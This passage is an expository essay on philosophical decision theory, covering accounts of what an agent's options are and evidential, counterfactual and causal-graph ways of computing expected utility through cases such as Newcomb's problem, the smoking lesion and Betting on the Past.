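But an agent may be unable even to try. Pollock imagines showing you a wooden block, burning it to nothing in an incinerator, and then asking you to paint it red. You can't even try to paint it, because nothing you did would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone is what prevents you. If he had only tricked you into believing this, you still couldn't try, though someone else could paint the block. Since some time always passes between choosing and acting, an agent can never be certain that her beliefs will still let her try when the time comes.

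Pollock's solution is to change the sum. Say you will get $10 whatever you do. Doing A brings another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Doing B brings another $1 for certain. A is the better choice. If we simply multiply each total by the chance of being able to try, however, A gets 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B gets 11. The mistake is to discount the $10 that was coming anyway. Pollock therefore discounts only what the attempt adds:

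value of A = P(can try A) × [EU(try A) − EU(do nothing, given that one can try A)]

Now A scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1. He proves that ranking actions this way is the same as ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A, and otherwise do nothing".

The last clause in the brackets deals with another case of false credit. Suppose you will have a $20 note only if you win a lottery at odds of a million to one, and the act in question is pointlessly turning that note round in your hand. You can only try this if you have won, so trying it appears to be worth $20. Comparing it with doing nothing *when you have the note* reduces its value to zero. The raised-arms example involves the same mistake of counting a condition of the act as a result.

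### Hedden's hiker

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, keeps the ordinary expected-utility sum but changes the list of options. His hiker, Jane, comes to a raging creek, mid-thigh deep. She is in fact able to ford it, to look for an easier crossing upstream, or to turn back, and fording it has the highest expected utility because she could then carry on without a detour. But she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden thinks she is not obliged to ford it. We would not call her irrational for staying on the bank, or predict that a rational person in her position would wade in.

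Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent is able to do and believes she is able to do. His third requirement is that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. He supports it with the case of Twin Jane, who has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires but stands at another creek, which she is not strong enough to ford. If fording is an option only for Jane, then Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to go home, but neither can tell which of them she is.

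The obvious definitions of an option each break one of these rules. If an agent's options are whatever she can do, Jane has an option she doesn't believe she has. If they are whatever she believes she can do, the overconfident Twin Jane has an option she can't carry out. If they are whatever she *knows* she can do, neither problem arises, but the two Janes have different options, because only one of them can know that she is able to cross.

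Hedden answers that options are decisions. Jane chooses between deciding to ford the creek, deciding to go upstream and deciding to turn back. Both Janes can decide to ford the creek, even though only one of them would reach the far side, and the expected utility of that decision takes into account that she might drown.

This works only if an agent's state of mind determines which decisions she can make. Hedden cites Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do something as long as you don't believe you would fail to do it even if you decided to. A puzzle from Gregory Kavka supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide *now* to drink a mildly toxic drink in an hour, whether or not you then drink it. But you know that once the money was settled you would change your mind and not drink, so it seems you can't make the decision.

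Pollock had already argued against the idea that options are decisions. He writes that deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, while running might delight her, so we can't judge the campaign by the effects of the decision. Hedden considers it a merit of his view that it counts the bad effects of deciding. He seems to be right, because Pollock can't run without first deciding to, and so can't run without facing any anger the decision causes.

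The marksman's decision is harder to describe. "He decides to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish his choice from thousands of similar ones, but if we describe the decision by the exact angle of the rifle, he doesn't know that this is what he is deciding. An agent also doesn't always know which decisions are open to her. Mullen lists several ways to be wrong about this. For example, a smoker may not realise that she is too addicted to make a real decision to stop.

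### Guardian angels, imps and the number 12 bus

Whether an agent can make a decision may also depend on things outside her mind. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a person who is free except that someone is secretly watching her, ready to step in if she is about to decide against the watcher's wishes. She decides as the watcher wants of her own accord, so the watcher never intervenes. Philosophers usually make the watcher a demon. If a demon would strike Jane down the moment before she decided to ford the creek, she can't decide to ford it, even though her beliefs and desires haven't changed.

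Hedden replies, in a 2012 article on options that Mullen quotes, that such agents fall outside the theory. A person in the grip of a demon cannot exercise her reason in the normal way, so there is nothing she rationally ought to do. In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) tests this reply by imagining that he has a guardian angel. He has some savings and can invest them wisely, buy lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. The angel cares about his health but not his finances, and will redirect his thoughts only if he is about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the tickets. Surely we can criticise him for not investing the money, and he cannot blame the angel, who did nothing. So the demands of reason still apply to him, even though a fact outside his mind has removed one of his three options.

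Hedden later narrowed his reply to cases where the demon blocks the option that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who hates to see people improve themselves and will block only the investment. If Koon jumped into the woodchipper when he could have bought lottery tickets, that would be a grave failure of reason despite the imp.

His general argument does not depend on demons. Someone is a *mental duplicate* of an agent if the two are in exactly the same internal mental state.

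1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. That duplicate cannot exercise any of the options she seems to have.
3. Someone who cannot exercise any of her apparent options has no options.
4. So any agent at any moment could have a mental duplicate with no options.
5. If an agent could have a mental duplicate with no options, the agent has none either.
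6. So no agent ever has any options.

Step 3 follows from the requirement that options be things the agent can do, and step 5 follows from the requirement that her mental state determine what her options are. Steps 4 and 6 only draw the consequences, which leaves four places to resist the argument.

Step 1 is hard to deny, since it requires only a bus that the duplicate hasn't seen. Step 2 depends on deciding taking time, which it does for us, and the argument is about us. Hedden does say elsewhere that ideally rational agents would need no time to do what reason requires. Koon rejects step 5. He thinks giving up step 3 would be far worse, because a theory that ignored our abilities could require us to do impossible things, such as cure cancer last Tuesday.

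Once mental states no longer fix the options, Koon sees little reason to limit them to decisions. On his account, an option says what the agent will do over the next short interval with everything she consciously controls, muscle by muscle. This gives the marksman his thousands of options, and Koon accepts such enormous lists. However, "I contract these muscles" entails that the muscles work, so an agent who isn't sure they work still evaluates the option as if they do. The same error arises in the case of Schwarz with his arms in the air. Koon also admits that the case of the imp is awkward for his account. If he buys the tickets in the mistaken belief that he could have invested the money, he has done what he ought to do, because he bought the best thing he could.

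Mullen instead gives up the claim behind step 3. He keeps the principle that "ought" implies "can" but applies it to what the agent ought to do rather than to her list of options. Her options are whatever she is certain she can do, and she ought to do *as much as she can* of the best one. For example, Barry is certain that he can pull any of three levers, and the first pays the most. Unknown to him, a demon will strike him down just before he succeeds in pulling it. Pulling it is still his best option, but the most he can do is try, so he ought to try. If the demon would strike before he could decide, there is nothing he ought to do.

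This seems right for Barry, but less so for the man with the imp. Mullen suggests that an agent ought not to take any option that scores below the best. The man with the imp thinks investing is best, so on this view he ought not to buy the tickets and ought not to jump into the woodchipper. Both acts get the same verdict, though they are very different.

*Options as mentalia*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, asks what people actually choose from, whereas the authors above ask which options a theory of rational choice should use. Economists tend to count every alternative that exists in the world. On that view, someone deciding where to take her partner for dinner is choosing between all the restaurants in town, including the ones she has never heard of. The paper argues that her actual set of options is smaller and depends on her mind.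 An option set can also include things that don't already exist in the world, as when a painter deliberates about what to paint. The paper therefore treats options as mental representations of things to do that the agent takes to be feasible for herself.

Because options on this account are mental, they are also finite in number, which fits the planner's marks from earlier better than it fits Lewis or Koon. The account separates two reasons why a choice might never occur to someone. One person from a poor background may be unable to picture becoming a doctor, while another can picture it but assumes that it isn't for people like her. The account is convincing as a description of deliberation, but it doesn't replace the others, because it puts fording the creek on an overconfident Twin Jane's list of options, and the marksman has no mental picture of most of the settings he controls.

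### Gambles and motor commands

Jeffrey saw the marksman's problem in the 1960s and noticed that learning has a similar one. When you look up at a grey sky, you don't become certain of anything very exact, but your credences change in particular ways. He suggested that an experience can move your credences to new values short of 1. Choices could work the same way, so that an option is a spread of probabilities over several propositions rather than a single proposition. When you choose to eat from the shrub, you choose a particular chance of eating a blueberry, another of eating a tutsan berry, and a tiny chance of finding that your arm won't move.

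This removes the need for certainty, and Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about it, but he objects that it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. For example, a robot might be able to send its motors a command that normally moves it left. A glass wall would stop it, and on a slippery floor the command works half the time. If the robot's credence is 0.7 in a dry floor and no wall, 0.2 in a slippery floor and no wall, and 0.1 in a wall, then its option is to move left with probability 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 and otherwise stay put. If it then learns that someone has probably mopped the floor, and the first two credences change to 0.1 and 0.8, its option is to move left with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

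A programmer could build that formula in, but if the command also failed on carpet, the robot could never learn this. The robot needs something fixed to attach its changing expectations to, and a probability distribution can't be that thing because the distribution is what changes.

Schwarz proposes giving the robot a *tag* for each motor command. The command is an electrical signal. The tag is an extra item in the robot's system of credences, connected to the command only in that choosing the tag triggers the command. The tag doesn't describe the command or its effects. The robot starts with some credence that it will move left given the tag, chooses the tag, sees what happens, and adjusts that credence. In time it can learn that the tag goes with moving left much more reliably on dry floors than on wet ones.

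Schwarz thinks we should model people in the same way. Whenever someone makes a choice, her beliefs and desires put her into some internal state that controls what she does next. Each such state has a tag, and these tags are her options. He calls them *primitive option propositions*, though he is willing to drop the word "proposition" for things that don't describe the world.

In the shrub case, one tag corresponds to reaching out and eating. Given that tag, the walker's credence is almost 0.2 that she will eat a blueberry and almost 0.8 that she will eat a tutsan berry, with the small remainder on paralysis. Her expected utility calculation therefore includes the risk of poisoning again. She also can't assume that her muscles work, because the tag doesn't entail it. The tag contains no information about the act, so everything she knows about it must enter the calculation through her predictions.

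Most of the five conditions now hold together. The tags are logically independent, and there is one for every state the marksman could put himself into, even if there are thousands. He can also become certain of the tag he chooses without going beyond his evidence, since this doesn't make him certain of anything about his joints, his rifle or the wind.

We can still describe options in decision tables with ordinary phrases rather than meaningless letters. "Eat a berry from the shrub" is usually close enough, because it hardly matters how the agent picks the berry, and the chance that her arm has just stopped working would rarely change what she should do. When failure is a real possibility, we can write "decide to eat" or "try to eat".

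Demons are still a problem for Ability. The walker might have a tag for turning left even though a demon would stop her from choosing it. Schwarz also imagines a demon who makes her decide to turn right whenever he sees that she is about to decide to turn left, and vice versa. A rational agent with good reason to go left would then choose the worse option. Schwarz sets these cases aside and limits decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions.

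He is more worried about someone who merely *suspects* a demon, since she may have full control and still need advice. If she thinks a demon might kill her just before she decides to turn left, she has a reason not to head towards that decision. But if we suppose that she decides to turn left, the demon can't have killed her first, so the sum leaves out the danger, just as it left out the poison. Pollock's formula leaves it out too, because it treats being unable to try as doing nothing, which is safe.

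Mullen's solution is to list the counterfactual "if she were able to decide to turn left, she would" as an option. This can be true of her even if the demon is real. If both are true, she dies, so her fear of the demon counts against the option, as it should. But the option is then a fact about how she is disposed to decide rather than something she does.

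## Three ways to calculate what would happen

An agent has to predict what each of its options would lead to, whether those options are movements, decisions or Schwarz's tags. In the formula for expected utility, this prediction is P_A(o), the probability of outcome o on the supposition that the agent does A. Decision theorists calculate it in three main ways: as a conditional probability, as the probability of a counterfactual, or by an intervention in a causal model. Joyce (1999) argues that evidential and causal decision theory agree about value and differ only about the standpoint from which an agent should assess its actions.

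### Conditional probability

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome *given* the action:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

To find P(o | A), the agent considers only the possibilities in which it does A and calculates what share of their total probability belongs to those in which o occurs.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

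| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 | 0.01 × 0 | 990,000 |
| Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 | 0.99 × 1,000 | 11,000 |

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. It does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

The usual complaint about this formula is that an action can be a sign of something without causing it. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the example that patients using the formula would avoid the doctor, because people who see doctors are more likely to be seriously ill. People using it would also tamper with barometers to prevent storms. An evidential decision theorist can reply that a patient who has already noticed her symptoms learns nothing more about her health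 from deciding to see a doctor.

The *smoking lesion* problem is harder to answer this way. In Kocurek's version, from *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and smoking. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Someone who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

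Suppose a town of 1,000 people has the following figures, and half of those with the lesion get cancer while nobody else does.

| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Non-smokers | 40 | 760 | 5% |

The probability of cancer is 0.4 for a smoker and 0.025 for a non-smoker. If smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has −1,000, the expected utility is 10 − 400 = −390 for smoking and −25 for not smoking. By this formula, she should not smoke, although abstaining would not affect the lesion. Most people who consider the case think she may as well smoke.

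Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the case less damaging by observing that if someone follows evidential or causal decision theory, her theory and her beliefs determine whether she smokes. The lesion can then influence her smoking only by influencing one of those. So the town's figures must come at least partly from people who decide in some other way, and she may have good reason to doubt that the figures apply to her. But this reply depends on what she knows about herself, and without that knowledge, the formula still gives her bad advice.

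### The probability of a counterfactual

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from a question people naturally ask before a big decision: what would happen if I did this? They replace the conditional probability with the agent's credence in a counterfactual:

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ o) × U(o)

The symbol A □→ o stands for "if the agent did A, o would happen".

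In Newcomb's problem, let q be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The predictor has already acted, so she uses the same q for both options:

- One box: q × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more whatever q is.

q depends on what the agent expects herself to do. If she is nearly certain she will take both boxes, q is about 0.01, so taking both is worth about 11,000 and taking one about 10,000. If she is nearly certain she will take one, q is about 0.99, and the figures are about 991,000 and 990,000. In each case, causal and evidential decision theory give almost the same value to the action she expects to take. Their values differ mainly for the action she expects *not* to take, which is where Salamon's puzzle arose.

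This calculation assumes that the contents of the box stay the same when the agent imagines choosing differently. *Two-boxing is irrational* challenges that assumption. An agent who hasn't made up her mind, and who trusts the predictor, has good reason to say "If I were to take both, I would get only $1,000", and it would be odd for her to say that she would get $1,001,000. If her credences match what she says, the counterfactual formula gives the same answer as the evidential one. So Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't support two-boxing until we add a rule for interpreting "if".

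### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis built that rule into the list of things the agent is uncertain about. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full statement of which outcome each option would bring about. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, give a simple version of his formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(o_A,K)

Here K runs over the dependency hypotheses, and o_A,K is the outcome that A would bring about if K is true. The agent's credence in K is the same for every option. For the walker with the umbrella, "it will rain" and "it will stay dry" can stand for the two hypotheses. Newcomb's problem also needs only two, but it helps to add a third that causal decision theorists reject.

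| Dependency hypothesis | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is full, whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty, whatever she does | $0 | $1,000 |
| The opaque box is full if she takes one box and empty if she takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 if either of the first two hypotheses is true, and loses her $999,000 if the last one is. If her credence in the last hypothesis were above one in a thousand, causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. It recommends taking both because, in the story, nothing she does now can affect what is in the box, which rules out the last hypothesis.

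Savage dealt with the cook's doubts about the rotten egg in much the same way, but he left the choice of suitable states to whoever drew up the table, while Lewis says what those states have to describe.

Gibbard and Harper's formula can misvalue an option when its outcome is chancy. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone who can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. She would lose $99 or $100, but there may be no fact about how the coin would land if she took the bet. Then "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" are both false. If her credence in each is zero, the formula values this terrible bet at zero, so she may take it. Lewis's hypotheses can avoid this problem by specifying the *chance* of each outcome. On the hypothesis that the coin would have an even chance of heads, the bet is worth −99.5.

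Gallow also proves that the two formulas agree if the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about and there is always a fact about which outcome each option would bring about. Brian Skyrms used almost the same formula as Lewis but distrusted ordinary counterfactuals because they are ambiguous. His hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence that are causally relevant to the outcome. This avoids an unexplained "would" but relies on an equally unexplained notion of influence.

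### Moving probability to the nearest world

According to Lewis, the counterfactual "If A were so, C would be so" is true, roughly, if C holds in those worlds where A holds that are most similar to ours. He explains in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that the relevant similarity consists of matching particular facts and conforming to the same laws of nature.

*Imaging* turns this idea into a way of revising credences. When the agent supposes that she does A, the probability of each world in which she doesn't do A moves to the most similar world in which she does. Conditional probability also removes the worlds without A, but it distributes their probability among all the remaining worlds in proportion to their existing probabilities.

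Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. There are four kinds of world to consider.

| World | Her credence | Given that she takes one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the probability of each world where she takes both boxes has moved to the world where she takes only one box and the contents are the same. The probability that the box is full therefore stays at 0.5.

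Suppose we instead take the most similar world to be one in which the predictor's success or failure stays the same. The 0.495 from "both boxes, empty" would then go to "one box, full", because the predictor is right in both. The 0.005 from "both boxes, full" would go to "one box, empty". The totals are 0.99 for "one box, full" and 0.01 for "one box, empty", as in the evidential calculation. So imaging favours two-boxing only if similarity depends more on the contents of the box than on whether the predictor is right.

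Lewis hoped to explain everything this method uses in terms of facts about what is where. Counterfactuals depend on similarity, similarity depends partly on laws, and laws are regularities that belong to the simplest and most informative description of the world. On this view, the arrangement of actual things determines what would happen, even if someone took an action that nobody actually takes. Lewis admitted that he could not make the account work for objective chances, which his dependency hypotheses specify.

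Even if Lewis is right, an agent can't compare whole worlds one by one. Pearl offers a shorter calculation.

### Surgery on a causal graph

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable in a situation and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. A node's *parents* are the variables with arrows into it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. In Salamon's example, the season affects whether a day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week both affect how many people go to the beach:

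Season → Sunny → Beach-goers ← Day of the week

She asks whether there would have been more people at the beach last Wednesday if it had been sunny. The method has three steps.

1. Start with the graph and its tables. Say that summer and winter each take up half the year, and that 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days are sunny. The beach is crowded on 60% of sunny Wednesdays and 10% of dull ones.
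2. Perform the "surgery". Leave the day at Wednesday, set "sunny" to yes, and cut the arrow from the season. Leave the other tables alone.
3. Recalculate. The probability of a crowd is now 0.6, compared with 0.35 for a Wednesday when we don't know the weather.

Pearl writes the supposition in step 2 as do(sunny) and calls it an *intervention*. We cut the arrow because making a day sunny would not change the time of year. *Learning* that a day was sunny would raise the probability that it was in summer from 0.5 to 0.8, but the intervention leaves it at 0.5. In this graph, the chance of a crowd is 0.6 either way, because the season affects the crowd only through the sunshine. If the summer holidays also brought people to the beach, the two probabilities of a crowd would differ.

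For a decision, we set the agent's action and give each outcome the probability it has after the surgery:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(A)) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, something about the agent, such as her character, affects both her action and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the payoff depends on the box and the action:

Action ← Character → Prediction → Opaque box

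To evaluate taking one box, we cut the arrow from character to action and set the action to "one box". No arrow leads from the action to the box, so the probability that the box is full stays at q. We then do the same for taking both boxes. The results are q × 1,000,000 and q × 1,000,000 + 1,000, as in Gibbard and Harper's calculation. (Setting her character instead of her action could reverse the recommendation.)

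Sjölander writes the same model as a set of equations, one for each variable. The equation for the payoff is

U := 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

where A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. An intervention deletes the equation that normally determines A and puts a fixed number in its place. Changing that number from 0 to 1 adds 1,000 to U and leaves Y alone. In Sjölander's notation, evidential decision theory picks the action with the highest E(U | A = a), the average payoff among agents who do a. Causal decision theory picks the one with the highest E(U(a)), the average payoff if everyone were made to do a. Both averages come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

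The smoking lesion problem shows that the calculation doesn't require an experiment. Its causal graph has arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, but none from smoking to cancer. Pearl proves that we can find the probability, after an intervention, of each combination of variable values that includes the chosen action by dividing the combination's original probability by the probability of the action given the action's causes.

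| Combination | Original probability | Probability of smoking given this lesion status | After do(smoke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, has the lesion | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Smokes, no lesion | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 |

After the intervention, the smoker has a 0.2 chance of having the lesion, the same as anyone else in the town. Her chance of cancer is 0.1 whether she smokes or not. Smoking is worth 10 − 100 = −90 and not smoking is worth −100, so she should smoke.

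Pearl also proves that intervention and imaging give the same answer if worlds with the same past count as equally similar, and if equally similar worlds receive probability in proportion to what they already had. The graph supplies the measure of similarity that imaging leaves open. In the table above, imaging kept the box contents fixed because they were part of the past when the agent chose.

Imaging can handle some suppositions that surgery can't. Pearl imagines a group of diners who regret not having asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Surgery can't be applied here because the supposition doesn't specify which of the two they would have asked for. Imaging gives an answer by assuming the driver's relative preferences stay the same. Suppose the drivers take 80% of customers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others. If all worlds count as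 equally similar, the two remaining restaurants get a probability of 0.5 each.

But one driver in ten might be paid by the third restaurant to take everyone there, while the others never go to it. If the drivers were told to avoid the first restaurant, those others would all go to the second, which would then get 90% of the customers. Pearl concludes that it is better for the graph to give no answer until someone specifies how the driver would choose. Vague options caused a similar problem for the agent who might close her eyes by accident.

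### What the graph must already contain

A causal graph gives an exact meaning to "if I take a2", even for an agent that is bound to take a1. The payoff equation has a value for every action, including those the agent never takes. The agent replaces only one equation in its model and keeps the others, so it doesn't have to imagine the laws of physics breaking.

However, the method requires quite a lot of prior information, including which way the arrows point. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, but an agent that drew an arrow from the barometer to the weather would go back to tampering with barometers to change the weather. A table of how often particular barometer readings and weather occur together doesn't show which graph is right. For this reason, Sjölander writes ":=" instead of an equals sign, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right.

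The graph must also include every common cause of any two of its variables, so that whatever it leaves out affects each variable independently of the others. If the agent had never heard of the lesion, she might draw a single arrow from smoking to cancer. Surgery on this graph would yield a 0.4 chance of cancer if she smokes, and she would refuse the cigarettes for the same bad reason as before.

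Actions that hardly anyone takes are also a problem for Pearl's formula, which divides by the probability of the action given its causes. If nobody with the lesion ever abstained, the formula would divide by zero, the same problem that arose in Jeffrey's model, and we could not learn from the town's figures what abstaining would do for them. An equation avoids this by giving a value for every action, but the agent needs other evidence that the equation is right. The assumption that changing the action would leave the other equations unchanged must also be correct. And the agent has to translate "if I did this" into particular variables to set, a step that Salamon admits she glosses over.

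In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents that spread their credence over several causal models. As in Sjölander's account, an action replaces a variable's equation with a constant. A model and the values of the variables it doesn't explain together determine the result of every action. Each such pair therefore serves as a dependency hypothesis, and an agent can average over these pairs just as Lewis's agent averages over K.

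Their two examples show why people discover some wrong models but keep believing others. In one, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escape, and the number of cobras goes up. The governor's model did not predict this, so he learns that it was wrong. In the other, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe that the sun would not rise without it. They have never missed a day, and the sun has always risen, so their observations fit their beliefs. They are wrong only about what would happen if they skipped the ritual, and they never find out because they always perform it.

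Pearl's method therefore reduces "would" to causal structure and a calculation, but it doesn't explain what causation is. An agent can test parts of the structure by experiment, which makes the structure more useful than a bare list of counterfactuals. Lewis instead explained causation through counterfactuals. Either approach might succeed, but we can't use Pearl's graphs to explain counterfactuals and then use counterfactuals to explain the arrows in those graphs.

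### What will happen and what would have happened

A commenter on Salamon's post pointed out that, in Pearl's terms, her beach calculation concerns an intervention, not a counterfactual. An example of a question about an intervention is "I am about to take an aspirin. Will my headache go away?" A counterfactual question combines what actually happened with a supposition that contradicts it, as in "I took an aspirin and my headache has gone. Would I still have it if I hadn't?"

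To answer the second kind of question, we first use what happened to learn about the hidden causes in that case, then perform the surgery. Suppose last Wednesday was dull but the beach was packed anyway. Something else probably drew people there, perhaps a concert. If it had been sunny, the beach would probably have been packed too, so the ordinary figure of 0.6 for sunny Wednesdays is too low for that day. Salamon's calculation applies to sunny Wednesdays in general and doesn't account for whatever was special about last Wednesday.

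No amount of ordinary experience is guaranteed to show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models (2026)*, a paper about programs that learn to predict the results of actions, proves this with an example. Let U be a hidden number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Action a always produces U. Action b produces U in one version of the world and 1 − U in the other. In both versions, each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even unlimited data about the results of each action would look the same. But if the agent does a and gets 0.9, then b would have produced 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

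Extra assumptions can close the gap. The paper describes a program that picks a boat's heading while a hidden current pushes the boat. Over a short time, the current pushes the boat by almost the same amount whatever its heading. The program therefore estimates where the boat would have ended up on another heading by adding the difference between its predictions for the two headings to the boat's actual final position. In four simulated environments, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. The correction fails when the hidden factor changes the effect of the action, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of the power the program sets.

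An agent making an ordinary decision doesn't need to close this gap. Patrik Hoyer told Pearl that to choose an action, we want the probability of the future given that action and everything we have observed so far. Pearl agrees, in *On Tim Maudlin’s Review of The Book of Why (2019)*, that one can calculate the average effects of actions by erasing arrows, without using counterfactuals. He reserves counterfactuals for questions such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's death.

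The example with U and 1 − U shows why the simpler calculation is enough. Before acting, the agent doesn't know U, and b has the same expected utility in both versions of the world. Lewis's dependency hypotheses distinguish the two versions because they specify the results of a and b together. But an option's expected utility depends only on how likely each of its own outcomes is, so the agent can choose correctly without knowing which results of a go with which results of b.

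Mueller and Pearl, on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, distinguish decisions based on a population's average effect from decisions based on an individual's. Sjölander proposes a *personal decision theory*, on which each agent maximises the payoff she herself would get. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining. If everyone follows the average, everyone smokes and only 60% do well, whereas everyone can do well if each person knows her own case. The intervention formula would give a person with that knowledge the same advice as personal decision theory, because she could include it in "everything we have observed so far".

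The exception is an agent whose values depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half the patients with some disease recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might save every patient who would have died and kill every patient who would have recovered. In both cases, a doctor who cares only about how many patients recover has no reason to prefer giving the drug or withholding it. But if she thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, she needs to know which case she is in, and she can't learn that from the trial's two recovery rates alone.

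## When a counterfactual is a poor guide to action

Hedden argued in 2023 that an agent may not need to think about causes at all if counterfactuals describe what each option would lead to. He thinks Gibbard and Harper's formula is a better guide than a theory based on what an agent's options would cause. He gives three kinds of case in which he thinks the two differ.

### A window, a walk and a bet

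In the first case, a woman wants a window broken and doesn't care how it happens. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window instead. Suppose she values a broken window at 10 and the effort of throwing at −1. The window breaks either way, so throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 10, and she should do nothing. But her throw would cause the window to break, so if she chose the act that would cause the best result, she would throw. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, because either rock would have been enough.

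The second case is about *constitution*. Someone has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or stay at home. She enjoys walks. She also cares what is for dessert, but walking won't change that. The walk is her act itself rather than an effect of it, and Hedden suggests that causal decision theory would therefore ignore its value.

Gallow replies that causal decision theory was a theory of counterfactuals from the start. Robert Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce all used them, and Skyrms accepted a version that did. The "causal" in the name refers to *influence*, or what an agent's choice makes a difference to. An agent's throw can cause a window to break without influencing whether it breaks, if it would have broken anyway. Gallow thinks causation matters for blame, since the agent would have to replace the window, but that influence matters for choice.

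The walk isn't a problem either, because Lewis's formula assigns utilities to combinations of an act and a state of the world. Suppose the walk and the cake are worth 2 each, jelly is worth 0, and cake and jelly are equally likely. Walking is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Both replies seem right. Hedden accepts that every existing version of causal decision theory advises against throwing the rock, so his first case counts against a slogan that causal decision theorists sometimes use, not against their formulas.

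Hedden's third case is harder. An agent must choose between two bets on a proposition Q, which is true if the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that she takes bet A. She is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | $10 | −$1 |

If she takes A, Q is almost certainly true and she wins $1. If she takes B, Q is false and she loses $1. So she should presumably take A. Hedden argues that causal decision theory recommends B, because B pays more whether or not Q is true and she has no influence over the past or the laws. Gallow answers that B can't pay more when Q is true, since she can't take B in a world whose past and laws guarantee that she takes A. Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every option, so he would not have counted Q as a dependency hypothesis.

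That blocks Hedden's argument for B, but it doesn't show that causal decision theory recommends A. Suppose she is going to take B. On Lewis's account, the most similar world in which she takes A shares our past until just before she chooses, when a small exception to our laws occurs. In that world the past and the laws don't guarantee her choice, so Q is false and A costs her $10. If p is her credence that she will take A, the expected utility of A is p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10, while that of B is −1 whatever p is. A has the higher expected utility only if p is above 9/11. By this calculation, an agent who initially expects to take B should take it.

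Hedden's theory gives the same advice if it uses the same counterfactuals. So replacing causes with counterfactuals doesn't help until we know which counterfactuals are true when the past and the laws of nature already determine the agent's choice.

### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) uses such agents to argue against causal decision theory. His best-known case is *Betting on the Past*, given here with the payoffs from Sandgren and Williamson's table. Let P be the claim that the universe was in a certain state at some past time and has certain laws. The agent knows that the past and the laws guarantee that she takes the second bet if P is true and the first bet if P is false.

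| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10 | $1 |
| Second bet | $2 | −$10 |

(In their prose, Sandgren and Williamson make the $1 a loss. The recommendations below are the same either way.)

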